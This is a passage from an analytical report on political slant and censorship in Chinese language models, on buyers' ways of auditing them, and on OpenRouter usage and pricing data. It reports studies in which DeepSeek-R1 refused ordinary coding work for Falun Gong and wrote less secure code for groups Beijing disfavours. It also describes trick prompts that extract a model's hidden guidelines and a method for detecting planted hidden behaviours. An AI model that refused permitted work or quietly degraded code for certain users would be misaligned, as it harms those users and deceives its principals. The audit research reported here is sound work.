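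Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller gap when they asked less obvious questions. For *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, they turned 1,200 Chinese-language news stories into general questions without names, dates or places. A story about a factory's layoffs, for example, would become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. They put the questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and had GPT-4o mark answers that contained even weak signs of Chinese state propaganda. In Simplified Chinese, it marked 82 of DeepSeek's answers (6.8%) and 58 of OpenAI's (4.8%). In English, it marked one of DeepSeek's and two of OpenAI's.

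In a sample, a human checker agreed with 80% of the marks on DeepSeek's answers and 87% of those on OpenAI's. If those rates held throughout, the counts in Simplified Chinese would fall to about 66 for DeepSeek and 50 for OpenAI. The models differed more clearly on the United States. GPT-4o marked 5% of DeepSeek's answers in Simplified Chinese as having an anti-American slant, and none of OpenAI's. The researchers work at Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, so they too have a stake in the dispute.

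A private owner's views can also show up in a model. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, recalls that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. That claim is unlikely to mislead anyone, but Uren worries about less absurd answers on subjects where Musk has an interest.

### Why slant is harder to notice than refusal

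A buyer can count refusals with a simple program. Pan and Xu searched short answers for a few phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", and the results agreed with human judgement more than 90% of the time. A slanted answer contains no such phrase, so a reader has to know what a fair answer would have included to recognise it.

According to ChinaFile, University of Southern California researchers found far more slanted answers than refusals in DeepSeek's R1. They asked it more than 600 questions on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, including the COVID-19 pandemic, the economy and media censorship. Fewer than 2% of the questions, about a dozen, produced no answer. The researchers then compared each answer with the reasoning R1 had written out first. More than 11% of the answers did not match the reasoning or the question, so a buyer who counted only refusals would have missed more than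 60 problems.

Pan and Xu found a much higher refusal rate for DeepSeek, about 36%. They asked different questions and counted a short apology as a refusal, whereas the Californian figure covers only cases where R1 gave no answer. Buyers therefore have reason to be wary of any single figure for how much a model censors.

The Californian method works only on models that show their reasoning, and it would miss a slanted answer if the reasoning was slanted from the start. Researchers at the China Media Project, an independent group in the United States, instead used trick prompts to make Alibaba's Qwen3 list the points it would follow when describing China's international reputation. One was "Avoid any negative or critical statements". Models sometimes give false explanations of their own behaviour, so the list doesn't prove that Alibaba trained Qwen3 on such a rule, although Qwen3's answers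 did favour Beijing.

Slant can also appear in answers about other countries. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, describes an Estonian report on what DeepSeek wrote about the killings in Bucha, a town Russian troops occupied in 2022. DeepSeek vaguely acknowledged international concern and added, unasked, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". In a separate audit, six models were asked seven questions about the war. DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its answers in Russian supported the Kremlin's account or added misleading details. A firm with Russian-speaking customers would learn little about this from testing the model in English.

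A good result in English is not certain either. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports on more than 100 prompts to DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen on about 30 topics. The answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin, whereas CAISI found large differences between languages. One possible reason is that these were finished chatbots, whose filters may block a subject in any language. DeepSeek refused most often and did so plainly, while Ernie and Qwen gave longer answers that were sometimes completely misleading. Buyers would probably notice DeepSeek's refusals first, even if Qwen's misleading answers did more harm.

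### Whether a political disposition can affect ordinary work

A firm that uses a model to write software may not care about the model's answers on Tibet, but it would care if political bias in the model made the software less secure. The American security company CrowdStrike reported such an effect in November 2025.

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied only the opening instruction, which told the model whom the code was for, such as a financial institution in Tibet or a cybersecurity company in Taiwan. The researchers tried 121 combinations of these details and ran every task five times with each, which produced 30,250 answers per model. Another language model graded the code for security, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of a sample of 85 answers that a person also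 graded. CrowdStrike ran R1's weights itself, so DeepSeek's own filters did not affect the answers.

When the prompt had no added phrase, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable. Uren gives 16% for a Western open-weight model, so R1 was not unusually bad. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, a 43% increase that CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes R1 planned the program in detail in its reasoning and then declined to write it. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because the refusal must come from the weights.

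Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking result, because it published a figure for the Tibetan control system but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other customers in Tibet. The numbers give his suspicion some support. Each combination of phrases produced 250 answers. If two groups of that size had the same true rate of vulnerable code, one would still come out at least 8.2 points above the other about once in every 70 comparisons, and CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but one example isn't enough to judge the size of those effects. The refusals are much stronger evidence, because the gap between 45% and almost nothing is too large to be luck.

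CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek intended the effect on code, if the effect is real. It suggests a form of "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow subject causes bad behaviour elsewhere. R1 may have learned to associate Uyghurs or Falun Gong with something bad, and then done worse work whenever they came up. CrowdStrike admits that it lacks the information to test this. Another possible explanation is that R1 might write worse code for any customer that seldom appears in its training text. CrowdStrike could have checked this by including a remote place that Beijing doesn't worry about, such as Bhutan, but its list of places was the United States, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet and the South China Sea.

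OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which DeepSeek wrote worse code for disfavoured groups or refused to help them. CrowdStrike ran both this experiment and the later one, so this is not an independent replication.

For most firms the direct risk is probably small, because they have no reason to mention Tibet when they ask for code. The risk is greater for a human rights group that does mention it. CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur organisation, and the site had a sign-up form and an administrator's page but did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and read the members' details. Every repeated attempt also had severe flaws. When the researchers asked for a football fan club's site instead, the flaws were much milder.

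### What another host or developer can change

A company that runs a Chinese model's weights itself avoids the filters on the developer's own service. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot's service sometimes told the user to change the subject and then deleted the whole conversation. Another host has no reason to copy that. But R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong happened on CrowdStrike's own machines, and they would also happen on an American cloud service.

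The values that remain are hard to remove because they aren't stored separately. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training alters the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter on top of a neutral model. Anyone who wants a different disposition has to train the model further and then check that the new training hasn't damaged something else.

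The American AI company Perplexity did this within weeks of R1's release. ChinaFile reports that the company said it had removed both political censorship and pro-Beijing bias from its version, R1 1776. A buyer could check the censorship claim fairly easily, because Pan and Xu have published all 145 of their questions. The bias claim is harder to check, for the same reasons that slant is hard to notice in the original.

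A model can stop refusing questions but still give slanted answers, as the Qwen version that hobbyists had altered did in Ko's test. Such a change could make the slant harder to notice, because users who once got a refusal now get a fluent answer that reflects Beijing's view. A system prompt like Ko's is an easy remedy, but it works only on subjects its author has thought of, and a firm would need to test whether it still works in long conversations.

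A model can pick up another model's dispositions without using its weights. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It showed nearly the same pattern as R1, often in a more extreme form, even though its original weights were American. Influence can also run from American models to Chinese ones. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's admission that some web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, from which its own model may have learned indirectly. The nationality of the company that releases a model is therefore an unreliable guide to where the model's dispositions came from.

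Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, argues that this is a general problem for countries that announce "national" models. He writes that most of these models are derivatives of a few families from elsewhere, and that further training on local text changes their style more than their knowledge or opinions. He relies on earlier research for the claim about opinions. His own measurements concern cost. He counted the tokens that seven tokenizers, the systems that divide text into tokens, need for the same document in 31 languages. In the newest commercial tokenizer he tested, from 2024, Amharic took 6.8 times as many tokens as English, so an Ethiopian customer who pays by the token would pay 6.8 times as much for the same text. A derivative normally keeps its parent's tokenizer and therefore this extra cost. Câmara's company develops its own language models, which gives him an interest in the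 argument.

### What a buyer can find out, and at what cost

Testing a model for refusals on a known subject is cheap. CAISI lists DeepSeek V4 Pro's price as $3.48 per million output tokens. If a firm asked it Pan and Xu's 145 questions in Chinese, ten times each, and every answer took 1,000 tokens, including any reasoning, the answers would cost about $5. The answers for all 100 rounds of their test would cost about $50. A program could count the refusals.

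Labour costs more, because a person who spent two minutes on each answer would need almost five hours to read one answer to every question. That person would also have to read Chinese and know the politics. The firm could use another model to read the answers, as Huang et al. and CrowdStrike did, but the firm would then depend on the judgement of a model whose values it also didn't choose.

Subtle effects on ordinary work take much more testing to detect. A firm would have to know which sensitive phrase to try, then examine about 400 programs written with it and 400 without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2% at the usual standard of statistical significance.

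*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method for buyers who don't know what to look for. When a model reads a prompt, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers record a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then train a second, trusted model to reproduce them. The trusted model learns how the suspect handles everyday requests, but not how it handles subjects missing from those prompts, such as Tiananmen. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and rank the groups by how much the activations differ. A large difference suggests that the suspect does something unusual with that subject.

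The method worked well on behaviours that researchers had planted. In one test, they had trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, and prompts of that kind stood out by about 200 standard deviations on the more sensitive of two measures. The method detected censorship less clearly. On a small version of Qwen2.5, politically sensitive Chinese subjects stood out by 5 standard deviations. On a small DeepSeek model the figure was 0.85, too low to separate them clearly from ordinary subjects. None of the relevant groups ranked among the ten highest, so someone who checked only those ten would have found no sign of censorship.

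Haselhorst and colleagues trace the difference they found to post-training, but they can't tell whether the developers intended it. For now the method is a tool for specialists. It requires the weights, so customers of closed models can't use it, and each audit involves training a second model. The researchers tested it only on models with seven to nine billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion.

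Buyers without the weights can run simpler tests. Câmara proposes eight that require only a chat window or a programming interface. For example, a buyer can ask which family a model comes from, hide an instruction in a document to see whether the model follows it, or ask it the same business question in ten fresh conversations and compare the answers. None of the eight measures political slant, though a buyer could adapt the last one by changing the language or the country in the question. Reading the developer's documents is easier still but may not reveal much. Stanford CRFM notes that DeepSeek's account of its training data does not make clear which material it collected itself and which came from existing collections.

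A firm can also check a random sample of its own customers' conversations. If a fault affects 1% of conversations, the firm needs to read about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the fault affects one in a thousand, the firm needs to read about 3,000. A booking service that read 300 conversations and found nothing wrong could be fairly confident that the fault affects few of its customers. But it wouldn't know how the model answers questions that nobody in the sample asked, such as questions about Taiwan.

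## Usage records: how far cheap models have spread

Usage records can show how many buyers have adopted cheap models, but not what those buyers knew about the models' dispositions. In autumn 2026, open-weight models handled more than three-quarters of the tokens on OpenRouter, a popular gateway, but only about a fifth of the tokens used by American companies, according to a survey. Both figures may well be right, because they cover different buyers.

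### OpenRouter's traffic

OpenRouter lets customers send requests to hundreds of models through one account, so switching models takes very little work. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed about 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025, in *State of AI*. They work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They had data on the model, the time and the number of tokens, but not the text, so the data can't show how often users asked a Chinese model about a subject on which it is slanted.

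Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of tokens in one week in late 2024 and nearly 30% in their best weeks of 2025. Over the year they averaged 13%, about the same as open-weight models from everywhere else, while closed models from outside China averaged 70%. The study counts models from Taiwan as Chinese. Judging by billing addresses, more than half of all usage came from outside the United States, but these addresses give the wrong location for some usage when a multinational pays for all its offices from one country.

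Taboga used OpenRouter's data to estimate how much traffic went to closed models from the four leading American laboratories, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Four laboratories' closed models (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

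The four laboratories' share fell sharply in 2026, but their traffic nearly tripled in the same six months and grew almost fortyfold over the whole period. Some customers left. Lindy, a start-up that sells AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But most of the fall in share came from new traffic going to other models, as one would expect if switching models is harder for existing projects than for new ones.

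The timing suggests that a low price wasn't enough by itself and that something else changed in 2026. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60. R1 was also roughly as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science. Yet a year later the four laboratories had lost only two points of share, and a study that Taboga cites put closed models as a whole at about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025.

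*State of AI, 2026* (OpenRouter, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Total weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens over that period. Closed-model traffic therefore grew about fifteenfold, from 3.7 trillion to 55 trillion tokens a week, but open-weight models accounted for roughly four-fifths of the total increase.

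Most of those open-weight models are Chinese, though the exact share is unclear. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, and American models 19 trillion. The other 80 trillion are unaccounted for, apparently because the article counts only the nine most popular models. The Chinese share was at least 53%.

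The same way of counting can make an ordinary week look like a surge. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that use of Chinese models jumped 51% in the week to 11 October. That would be about 29 trillion more tokens, but OpenRouter's total grew by only 6 trillion that week. Another Chinese model probably entered the list, and its existing traffic was counted as growth.

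### American companies on OpenRouter

Chinese models handle about 60% of AI use on OpenRouter by American companies, according to OpenRouter's data. Many articles report this number as if it covered all American companies.

Park's *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46% of US enterprise token* traces the earlier part of the series to a CNBC investigation published on 7 July 2026. Chinese models had 4.5% of these companies' tokens in the first half of 2025 and averaged 11% over the twelve months before February 2026. They have had at least 30% in every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* repeats CNBC's figures but describes them as shares of all the platform's traffic. The 11% is close to the 13% that Aubakirova and colleagues found for all customers, so American companies may not have differed much from other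 customers until early 2026.

eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) credits Bloomberg with the figure of roughly 60% for July. It also quotes an estimate by GuruFocus, a financial data company, of 63% in the first week of that month. Minevich (2026), in *The AI 'death zone' is here*, an opinion piece by an investor, calls 58% in mid-July a record. If the first week had reached 63%, then 58% was no record, so the two figures probably rest on different definitions of a company or a Chinese model. Minevich also puts OpenRouter's traffic at more than 20 trillion tokens a week, when Taboga's estimate for late July is 58 trillion.

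Despite these discrepancies, it is clear enough that the share of tokens going to Chinese models rose. American companies on OpenRouter sent them about 5% of their tokens in early 2025 and more than half by July 2026. The Chinese share was still above half in the later figures from October and November, which cover customers in all countries.

### Tokens and money

A model can process most of the tokens and still bring in little revenue if its tokens are cheap. Three companies have each compared token use with spending: OpenRouter, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, and Vercel, an American company that runs its own gateway.

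| Buyers | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter's customers | November 2026 | 73% to 78% | just over a quarter |
| Vercel's customers | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| American companies (Menlo Ventures) | September 2025 | 11% | 6% |
| American companies (Menlo Ventures) | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |

The last two rows come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on AI in business. In September 2026 a polling company surveyed about 400 American decision-makers who together controlled more than $4 billion of AI spending. 岳 (2026) summarises the results in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, an article in China's National Business Daily. Open-weight models gained tokens but lost spending because their average price fell by about two-thirds in a year, to $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models.

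Chinese models accounted for 89% of what these American companies spent on open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi had 61%, DeepSeek 15%, Zhipu's GLM 11% and Qwen 3%. Meta's Llama, the most popular American family, had 7%. But open-weight models made up only 4% of the companies' spending on models, so about 3.6% of the total went to Chinese ones. Anthropic received 55% of their spending on direct access to models, and OpenAI received 31%.

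Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic and has a large stake in its success. Menlo's website congratulates the company on going public. A report that American companies spend little on open-weight models suits Anthropic's shareholders. OpenRouter has the opposite interest, since it does better when customers compare many suppliers.

Still, the 19% and 78% figures could both be right. OpenRouter records only the traffic that passes through it, which Yicai Global notes excludes developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run themselves. That traffic is also small beside the market Menlo Ventures describes. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), another Chinese report on the survey, open-weight models were handling about 2.9 quadrillion tokens a month by September. OpenRouter processed 3.13 quadrillion tokens in a whole year, for open and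 closed models together.

OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service made for comparing models, and they can try a cheaper model within minutes. A bank with a contract, a security review and a year of work built on Claude can't switch that quickly. The 78% is therefore a better guide to what buyers do when switching is easy, and the 19% to what large companies do in practice.

Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* counts businesses rather than tokens. Ramp handles companies' spending, so it can see whom they pay. In June 2026, 5.8% of the businesses that paid for AI used a platform giving access to many models, up from 4.5% in January. Nolan (2026) reports 6.1% for July in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*. Ramp calls this share an imperfect proxy for the use of Chinese models. A firm may use such a platform only for American models, and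 one that runs Qwen on its own machines doesn't appear in the count.

Ramp also found that the median business on such a platform spent $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median business that paid for any AI. As in the switching example, heavy users have the most to save, so a shortage of money may not fully explain why firms adopt these models.

On OpenRouter, cheap models spread mainly through new traffic, but Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, found that businesses buying AI for the first time still choose the established American laboratories. Anthropic's share of businesses rose by 1.1 percentage points in July to 43.5%, and OpenAI's reached 39.7%. New buyers may want a ready-made product with support, and may not have enough traffic to make shopping around worthwhile until later. So cheap models seem to gain most from new projects at experienced firms.

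Spending is the right measure for an investor, but it is misleading as a measure of how far values have spread, because a cheap answer about Taiwan is as slanted as an expensive one. Token counts are misleading too, because most tokens are never part of an answer.

An AI agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task, resends the earlier instructions and results with each call. In October 2026 the average request from an agent on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. About 99% of the agents' tokens were input, so the model generated fewer than 1,000 tokens per request. By November agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 21% of requests. A Chinese model could therefore process most of OpenRouter's tokens by handling computer code for agents, without answering anyone's questions about political subjects such as Taiwan.

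### Downloads and consumer use

A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers doesn't appear in OpenRouter's traffic and pays the model's developer nothing. Download counts are the obvious way to look for such companies. Minevich writes that Alibaba's Qwen family has passed a billion downloads and replaced Llama as the most downloaded open-weight family. Yet Qwen received only 3% of the open-weight spending in Menlo's survey, while Kimi received 61%. Companies that run Qwen themselves may explain part of the gap between Qwen's downloads and its share of spending.

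The billion downloads make it likely that many people have tried Qwen, but they can't be converted into a market share. One company may download the same weights many times as its machines start up, while another may download them once and serve millions of customers. Download counts also don't show whether anyone kept the model.

Records of consumer use are the least visible, but consumers may be the most exposed to a model's politics because they are more likely than businesses to ask it about history or the news. Microsoft estimates that use of DeepSeek's chatbot is highest in China, Belarus, Cuba and Russia, and substantial in several African states.

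These countries differ in ways unrelated to the values their users prefer. OpenAI and its American rivals don't officially serve the first four, so a Cuban who uses DeepSeek has not chosen it over ChatGPT. African users more often have a choice, but DeepSeek's chatbot is free and comes installed on some phones, so many people use it without ever comparing it with anything else. Its popularity in Africa is therefore reasonable evidence that Beijing's censorship doesn't drive users away, though they may not know about it.

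Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and sells American models to governments and companies, so it benefits if people regard DeepSeek's spread as a threat. This is no reason to think Microsoft invented the pattern, which fits where American services are missing, but somebody who doesn't sell a competing product should confirm its country estimates.

### Causes other than price

American companies that use Chinese models usually give price as the reason. Justin Summerville of OpenRouter says Chinese open-weight models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla compares using the best models for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". Xiaomi cut the price of its MiMo models by as much as 99% in May 2026, and according to Minevich, MiMo V2.5 was the most used model on OpenRouter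 in July.

But Chinese models were already cheap in 2025. OpenRouter attributes the shift in 2026 to open-weight models becoming good enough to run agents. It says that in January and February, only a few laboratories had models that could work well without constant supervision.

The prices that agents paid support this account. In the week of 5 January, agents on OpenRouter paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens, while people paid $0.82. By the week of 9 November, agents were paying $0.12 and people $0.41. Agents evidently started on expensive models and moved to cheap ones once those could do the job. They also gave customers a much stronger reason to care about price, because somebody whose agent uses 24 times as many tokens per request saves 24 times as much by switching. The growth of agents therefore mostly helps explain why price started to matter, rather than competing with the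 price explanation.

Free versions of models are also widely used. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* list them separately, and the free versions of MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra were among the ten most used models in the week to 6 September. Together they handled about 8.7 trillion of the top ten's 75.6 trillion tokens, or 11%. A hobbyist trying a free model is weaker evidence of acceptance than a company paying for one. But free use can't explain all of the platform's growth, since paid tokens alone grew 52-fold between early January and late November.

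American laboratories' pricing may also have contributed. The Decoder reports that the American laboratories' prices per token kept rising while Chinese models remained cheap. These laboratories also sell their coding agents by subscription, and a programmer who uses Claude through Anthropic's subscription doesn't appear in OpenRouter's records. If enough people who prefer Claude subscribe, OpenRouter will be left with the customers who pay by the token, and its figures will exaggerate the shift to Chinese models. The exaggeration would grow whenever subscriptions became better value, even if nobody changed models.

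The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, and they returned on 1 July. In between, some customers couldn't buy the best American models at any price. Nolan describes the episode, in the case of Claude Fable 5, as a brief suspension of foreign access on national security grounds. The withdrawal may seem to explain the difference between CNBC's highest weekly figure for American companies (46%) and Bloomberg's figure for July (about 60%).

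The withdrawal's direct effect was probably small. In Ramp's data, Fable 5 accounts for 6% of the tokens that businesses buy from Anthropic, and Minevich puts Anthropic at about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens. If both figures applied to the same customers, Fable 5 would have less than 1% of the traffic, so even a complete move from Fable 5 to DeepSeek could not shift the Chinese share by 14 points. Fable 5 may have been more popular before the withdrawal, and the second model would add some traffic, but the gap between 1% and 14 points is large.

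The indirect effect could be more important. A company that has lost access to a model has a good reason to prefer weights that nobody can withdraw, whatever it thinks of Chinese politics. The records don't distinguish that motive from price. They do show that the trend began before the withdrawal, because Chinese models had been above 30% among American companies since February. It also continued after the models came back, with open-weight models gaining share until late November.

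### Clues about values

Market shares reflect all of these causes at once, so it would be better to compare two versions of the same model that differ mainly in their values. R1 and R1 1776 come close to this. Perplexity said it made R1 1776 by removing censorship and pro-Beijing bias from R1. If many buyers disliked R1's politics but wanted its low price and good reasoning, R1 1776 should have attracted many users.

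There is little sign on OpenRouter of demand for R1 1776, Perplexity's altered version of DeepSeek's R1. Aubakirova and colleagues rank the developers of open-weight models by tokens from November 2024 to November 2025. DeepSeek is first with 14.37 trillion and Google is tenth with 0.82 trillion. Perplexity isn't in the top ten, so all its open-weight models together, including R1 1776, had less than 6% as much traffic as DeepSeek's. The German company TNG, which combines DeepSeek's models into faster ones, is on the list with 1.13 trillion tokens, so customers were evidently willing to use an altered DeepSeek model when they wanted what the alteration offered.

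This comparison is rough. DeepSeek's total includes its other models, some of them newer than R1 1776, and the comparison leaves out people who used R1 1776 on Perplexity's own service. Many customers may never have heard of the altered version, and those who only needed help with code had no reason to look for it. The low traffic could therefore mean that customers didn't care about R1's politics or that they didn't know about them.

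Few companies seem to alter a model's values for themselves. According to 观察者网, only 10% of developers working with AI in Menlo's survey had trained an existing model further, up from 6% a year earlier, and 91% of those relied on outside partners. The rest use models more or less as the developer trained them, apart from any system prompts and filters. The examples companies have publicised are about performance. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, trained Moonshot's Kimi K3 further to improve its complex legal work, and Nolan's account of the result covers legal tasks, not Chinese politics.

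In August 2026, an accidental test showed how buyers react when they learn where a model comes from. Programmers had already praised Ox Alpha, a model released without a developer's name, when the Chinese laboratory Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) confirmed that it had built the model and renamed it GLM-5.3-Flash. In the week to 6 September, it was the third most used model on OpenRouter, with 12.4 trillion tokens, and its traffic had doubled. It was still handling about 12.2 trillion tokens a week in late November. This suggests that few programmers objected to Chinese values strongly enough to stop using it.

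The test was far from clean because the announcement also brought publicity, a published price of $0.15 per million input tokens and a proper release, any of which could have hidden a loss of customers who minded where the model came from. Many programmers may also have guessed that the model was Chinese. But it shows that people will adopt a model without knowing whose values it has, and that its use kept growing after they found out.

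Companies that build on a Chinese model have to decide whether to tell their customers, and their choice shows what reaction they expect. Thomson Reuters announced in August that its new model, Thomson-1, was based on a system it had adapted from Qwen. Thomson-1 will review documents, which the company previously used Claude to do. Harvey was equally open about using Kimi K3. Lawyers are cautious customers, and both companies apparently judged that a Chinese base would not put them off, or at least that disclosing it would do less damage than having customers find out later.

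Users of other products may not know that they are using a Chinese model. An article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026), notes that Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor released in March 2026, is built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. A programmer who selects Composer 2 sees an American company's name, and market shares based on customers' own choices would not show a decision to use a Chinese model.

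## Demand estimates: price sensitivity and the cost of switching

The usage records show that cheap models spread, but not how much of the spread their low prices caused. Economists measure buyers' response to price with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% change in price. It is normally negative, because use falls when the price rises. With an elasticity of −2, a 10% price cut goes with about 20% more use, while with −0.5 it goes with about 5% more and the seller loses revenue.

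The elasticity also determines how large a discount would make up for an unpopular disposition. Suppose a disposition reduces a model's sales by a fifth. The seller could recover those sales by cutting the price by about 11% if the elasticity is −2, but would have to cut it by 36% if the elasticity is −0.5.

### Why the elasticity is hard to estimate

Price sensitivity is hard to estimate from how a model's use responds to price changes, because sellers seldom change the price of an existing model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tracked prices on OpenRouter until December 2025 and found that 1.8% of prices for closed models and 5.5% of prices for open-weight models changed in an average week. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, studied 53 models over 27 weeks and found that changes in individual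 models' prices made up only 0.02% of all price variation, with the rest due to differences between models.

Those differences are a poor guide to price sensitivity, because expensive models are usually better. In figures from Aubakirova and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 38 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small model, and handled about 9,000 times as many tokens. A researcher who ignored quality would wrongly conclude that high prices attract customers.

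Demand can also affect price. If a host cuts its price because customers are leaving, its low price will coincide with low use, and customers will look less sensitive to price than they are.

### Three estimates

Demirer and colleagues control for model quality by comparing hosts of the same model from day to day. The hosts run the same weights, so if one of them cuts its price and gains traffic from the others, a better model can't explain the gain. They estimate an elasticity slightly more negative than −1, so a host that cuts its price by 10% gets a little over 10% more use and about the same revenue.

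That is a weak response for customers who can get the same model elsewhere. Nagle and Yue (2025) point out in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that OpenRouter by default divides requests among a model's hosts according to price, so the estimate may partly measure OpenRouter's software rather than customers' choices. It also doesn't measure how readily customers would accept different values, because every host of a model sells the same weights.

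Aubakirova and colleagues plotted the use of many models against their price and drew a nearly flat line through the points, on which a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. They conclude that demand responds little to price. But their line compares models of very different quality, so it may be flat because customers pay more for better models, even if each customer would readily switch to the cheaper of two equally good ones.

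Lisk combined models into 20 products, each made up of one developer's models in one class (flagship, balanced or value). The average price of such a product moves far more than the price of a single model, and these movements make up 23% of the variation. Lisk then estimated this equation, known as a nested logit:

ln(s_jt) − ln(s_0t) = α ln(p_jt) + σ ln(s_j|g,t) + X_jt β + δ_t + ξ_jt

On the left, s_jt is product j's share of the market in week t, and s_0t is the share of everything that customers use instead of these 20 products. The left side measures how popular a product is compared with using none of them. p_jt is the product's average price, and s_j|g,t is its share within its group g, which is either open-weight or closed. X_jt stands for known characteristics, such as a quality score based on people's votes, and β for their effects. δ_t covers anything that affects all products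 in a given week, and ξ_jt covers everything else that makes a product popular or unpopular. Buyers' dislike of a model's politics would mostly end up in ξ_jt, mixed with the effects of its brand, reliability and the contracts on offer.

α measures how strongly price affects popularity, and Lisk estimates it at −0.211. σ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the products within a group compete. At 0, customers who leave a closed model spread out over all other products in proportion to their market shares. Close to 1, nearly all of them choose another closed model. Lisk's estimate is 0.78.

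In a model of this kind, a product's own-price elasticity depends on both numbers:

α ÷ (1 − σ) × [1 − σ s_j|g,t − (1 − σ) s_jt]

For a product with 20% of its group and 8% of the whole market, this gives −0.211 ÷ 0.22 × 0.826, or about −0.79. Lisk's average over all products is −0.78.

The average price of a product can fall without any price cut if customers move to its cheaper models. Lisk uses instrumental variables to separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price. These are quantities that should affect price but not directly affect a product's popularity. One is the quality of the developer's other products, which is a doubtful choice because a strong flagship may attract customers to the developer's cheaper models.

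Lisk also had to assume a market size, because OpenRouter's records don't show what customers use elsewhere. For the main estimate, Lisk assumes that the market is twice the recorded use. The elasticity is −1.10 if the market is 1.5 times recorded use and −1.21 if it is 2.5 times. At three times, the equation gives the absurd result that higher prices increase use.

| Study | What it compares | Use after a 10% price cut | Seller's revenue |
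|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same model | Up slightly more than 10% | About the same |
| Lisk | One developer's class of models over time | Up about 8% | Down about 3% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models at different prices | Up 0.5% to 0.7% | Down more than 9% |

*Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by the blogger whoisnnamdi, also analysed OpenRouter's data and found an elasticity of almost exactly −1. Price explained only 18% of the variation in a model's use. The two estimates that deal best with quality therefore suggest an elasticity of around −1, at least for small price changes in 2025.

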